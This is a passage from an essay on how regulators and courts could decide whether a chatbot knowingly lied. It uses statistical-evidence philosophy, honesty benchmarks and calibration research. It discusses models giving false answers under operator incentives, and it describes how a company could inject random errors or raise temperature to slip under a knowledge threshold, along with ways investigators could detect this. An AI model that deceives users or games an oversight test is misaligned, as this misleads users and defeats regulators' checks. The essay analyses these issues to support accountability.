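A neutral rate of 95 percent on an open question is good proof, on both accounts, that the model had the answer. What the model learned in training explains the correct replies, much as the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. The finding is also sensitive, because the rate would have been very different if the model had never learned the answer.

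The same rate is weak proof that the disputed reply was a knowing falsehood. Having the right height stored in its weights doesn't cause a model to state the wrong one, and the neutral rate would still have been 95 percent if the reply had been an honest mistake. Enoch and colleagues suggest that character evidence, such as a defendant's past record, is a kind of statistic about one person. People distrust it because it seems to have too little to do with the particular act. A neutral rate has the same defect, since it describes the system that gave the reply but not the reply itself.

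The rate under the disputed prompt is stronger evidence because the disputed reply and the resampled ones came from the same weights and the same prompt, so a distorting prompt would explain them all. Thomson reasons similarly about employment discrimination. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial make-up from the local population, that suggests an intention to discriminate, which would explain both the statistics and the rejection of a particular applicant. She therefore counts these figures as individualized evidence.

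Showing that a prompt distorts replies doesn't show that it caused a particular one. The shares calculated above, 56 and 94 percent, are close to the probabilities that Red Cab and Tice were responsible. Anyone who wouldn't convict Tice of murder should hesitate to find, on the share alone, that the incentive produced this particular falsehood. A regulator who wants the shop to remove the instruction doesn't face this difficulty, because she doesn't have to say which false replies it caused. For a single user, the reasoning or the search logs from that run may settle the question.

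Michael Pardo argues that courts should care about safety, the condition that a finding couldn't easily have been wrong, instead of sensitivity. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their sensitivity-based account and doubt the value of safety here. The choice makes little difference to the chatbot case, because a finding of lying that rests only on a neutral rate fails both conditions. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that the rodeo example is unlike real litigation, which starts from a specified act, not from a defendant who may have done something. A complaint about one reply specifies an act, but an inquiry that began with a chatbot's error rate and assumed that some of the errors must be lies would not.

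### Four possible rules

A regulator might want a rule that applies to every complaint, and the simplest is a fixed threshold, such as treating a model as knowing any fact that it gets right at least 90 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues' consistency check is a rule of this type. The idea also fits legal probabilism, the view that probability theory can make legal standards of proof precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes the paradoxes above as a key challenge to that view. A threshold is easy to apply, and companies can predict the result.

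A cutoff of 90 correct replies out of 100 is less exact than it looks. A model whose true rate is exactly 90 percent would meet it only 58 percent of the time and miss it by chance the rest. The cutoff also doesn't account for how often a guess would be right, and it doesn't address the disputed reply.

A rebuttable presumption is more flexible. Above the threshold, the company would have to explain the false reply or lose. The case for this is that the company usually has the system prompt, the logs and the exact model version, which the user lacks. The company might offer one of Smith and colleagues' alternative explanations, such as role-play or a belief that the prompt changed.

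A presumption of lying would be wrong about nearly all the false replies in the earlier example of a million people asking case B's question, where only about 2 percent of those replies were knowing falsehoods. The presumption would also penalise accuracy, because a company whose model was right 95 percent of the time would have to defend itself, while a company whose model was right 60 percent of the time would not.

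Enoch and colleagues' point about deterrence suggests a better trigger for the presumption. The neutral rate stays the same whether or not a shop tells its chatbot to hide defects, so a presumption based on that rate gives the shop no reason to avoid such instructions. If the presumption instead applied when the disputed prompt produced far more false replies than the neutral one, it would depend on what the shop did.

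An adjudicator could also grade the findings and match the sanctions to them. The findings might be that the model lacked the answer, that it had the answer but made a mistake, that the operator's instructions distorted the reply, or that the model made a statement it held to be false. The law already grades mental states by separating negligence, recklessness and knowledge. Thomson's account offers some support too, because she holds that speakers need more assurance before claiming to know something when the listener would lose more from a mistake. The same kind of error could therefore bring a correction if it concerned a mountain and a fine if it concerned a drug.

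Graded sanctions make any single cut-off less important, but they require more evidence and judgement. They should not become a formula that multiplies damages by the rate. In Cohen's rodeo example, that formula would charge each of the 1,000 spectators 50.1 percent of the admission price. The organisers would collect exactly the 501 admissions they were owed, but nearly half the money would come from people who had already paid.

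The last option is to drop the question of knowledge and ask whether the company took reasonable care, or whether its product was accurate enough. The friend-of-the-court brief in the Walters case suggested a similar approach when it proposed products liability. The adjudicator could then work with things she can measure, without needing a theory of machine belief. Some precautions are easy to test. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful to the system prompt, the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models rose by about 9 and 12 percent. Those models are old, but a company could run the same test on its own product in a day.

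However, a standard based only on accuracy would miss whether a model is honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A regulator who looked only at accuracy would have rewarded the larger models. Such a standard could also push companies to have their chatbots refuse obscure questions, including those they usually answer correctly. And many existing laws, such as those on fraud, depend on what a speaker knew or believed. Enoch and colleagues' case against valuing knowledge concerns what the court must know, so it doesn't automatically apply to what the defendant knew. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* makes this distinction, and leaves open whether words like "knew" in legal rules mean what philosophers mean by them.

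For ordinary complaints, a standard of care seems the best of these rules, because most false replies are accidents and the user's loss is the same whether or not the model knew the truth. Findings of knowing falsehood are still worth keeping for cases where the disputed prompt changes the answer. In those cases, comparing answers across prompts should provide evidence that a threshold can't.

### Adding randomness to avoid a finding

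A company could also easily get around a fixed threshold. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time and the threshold is 90 percent. The company could have its software replace one reply in ten, at random, with a plausible wrong answer. The rate would fall to 85.5 percent, and under the rule the model would no longer count as knowing the fact, although its weights had not changed. Raising the temperature would also lower the rate. In the earlier one-token example, a temperature of 2 cut it from 95 percent to 81 percent.

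The added errors would also make a deliberate falsehood harder to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. With a neutral error rate of 14.5 percent, the 18-to-1 ratio from a single false reply in case B would fall to about 6 to 1.

Doing this across a whole product would nearly triple the errors that customers see. Adding randomness only to awkward subjects, such as product recalls, would add far fewer. An investigator can look for this by comparing rates on awkward and harmless questions of similar difficulty, and by requesting the model's probabilities before the software alters them. The contrast between prompts is harder to hide. If the same replacement applied to every conversation, the correct-answer rate in the last setting would still fall from about 86 percent to 9 percent when the incentive appeared.

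Companies have good reasons to use some randomness, including more varied writing, so a high temperature proves nothing by itself. But an email proposing to raise the temperature to stay under the threshold would be far better evidence of what people at the company knew than any rate. Under a standard of care, raising it would weaken the company's position, because every added error would count against the company.

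A company that wants to advertise what its model knows could do the opposite and raise the rate above the threshold. If the answer in case A is one token long, setting the temperature to 0 raises the rate from 60 to 100 percent.

### Stating a shaky answer as certain

A user who can't prove that a model lied may still have a good complaint about its wording. If the model is right 60 percent of the time and flatly states that the mountain is 1,622 metres high, it has presented a doubtful answer as settled, and the user can object to that without showing that the model believed 1,611.

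Two of Thomson's examples show what is wrong with this. In one, Andrew tosses a coin to decide whether to tell Boris "I know", although he knows that Boris will lose money if he relies on a false answer. Andrew acts badly even if his answer turns out to be true. A model that is split evenly between two heights and flatly states whichever one the decoder draws does much the same thing. In the other, Alfred tells Bert that he knows Bert will lose the lottery, so Bert might as well throw away his tickets. Alfred's only evidence is the 95 percent odds. Thomson thinks Bert is entitled to complain whether he wins or loses, because Alfred claimed inside information that he didn't have. Alfred could have said "You will very probably lose" instead, and that would have been fine.

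So even a rate of 95 percent doesn't always justify a flat statement if the listener stands to lose a lot.

Researchers can measure the mismatch. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) compares how decisive a model's wording is with how consistently the model gives the same answer across samples. As a simple version, score a flat statement as 1 and subtract the share of samples that agree with it. For a model that never hedges, the average gap over all its replies is

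$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of samples that give answer $i$. In case A with one rival answer, the gap is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.48. With forty scattered errors it is 0.64, and in case B with one rival answer it is about 0.10. By this measure, flat wording in case A is about five to seven times as misleading as in case B.

The 2024 study concluded that two Gemini models and two GPT models were poor at matching their wording to their consistency. They hedged only under the two prompts that asked for uncertainty, and their average decisiveness fell only slightly. Those models are now old. The Qwen model that Jenane and colleagues tested more recently also misjudged its own error rate, but much less after they trained it, so developers can reduce the problem.

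Confidence expressed in words is harder to score than confidence expressed in numbers, since people disagree about how sure "I believe" sounds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used a language model to write 50 sentences for a question, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to a refusal to answer, and had people rate how confident such sentences sound. An adjudicator could use a scale of this kind or ask several ordinary readers how sure a disputed reply sounds.

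A company might respond by hedging every answer. The measure also detects this, because a reply that sounds 50 percent sure has a gap of 0.45 when the model gives that answer 95 percent of the time. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is no better, since it appears beside reliable and unreliable answers alike.

Like semantic entropy, this measure misses errors that repeat, so a model that gives the same wrong height in every reply would pass the test.
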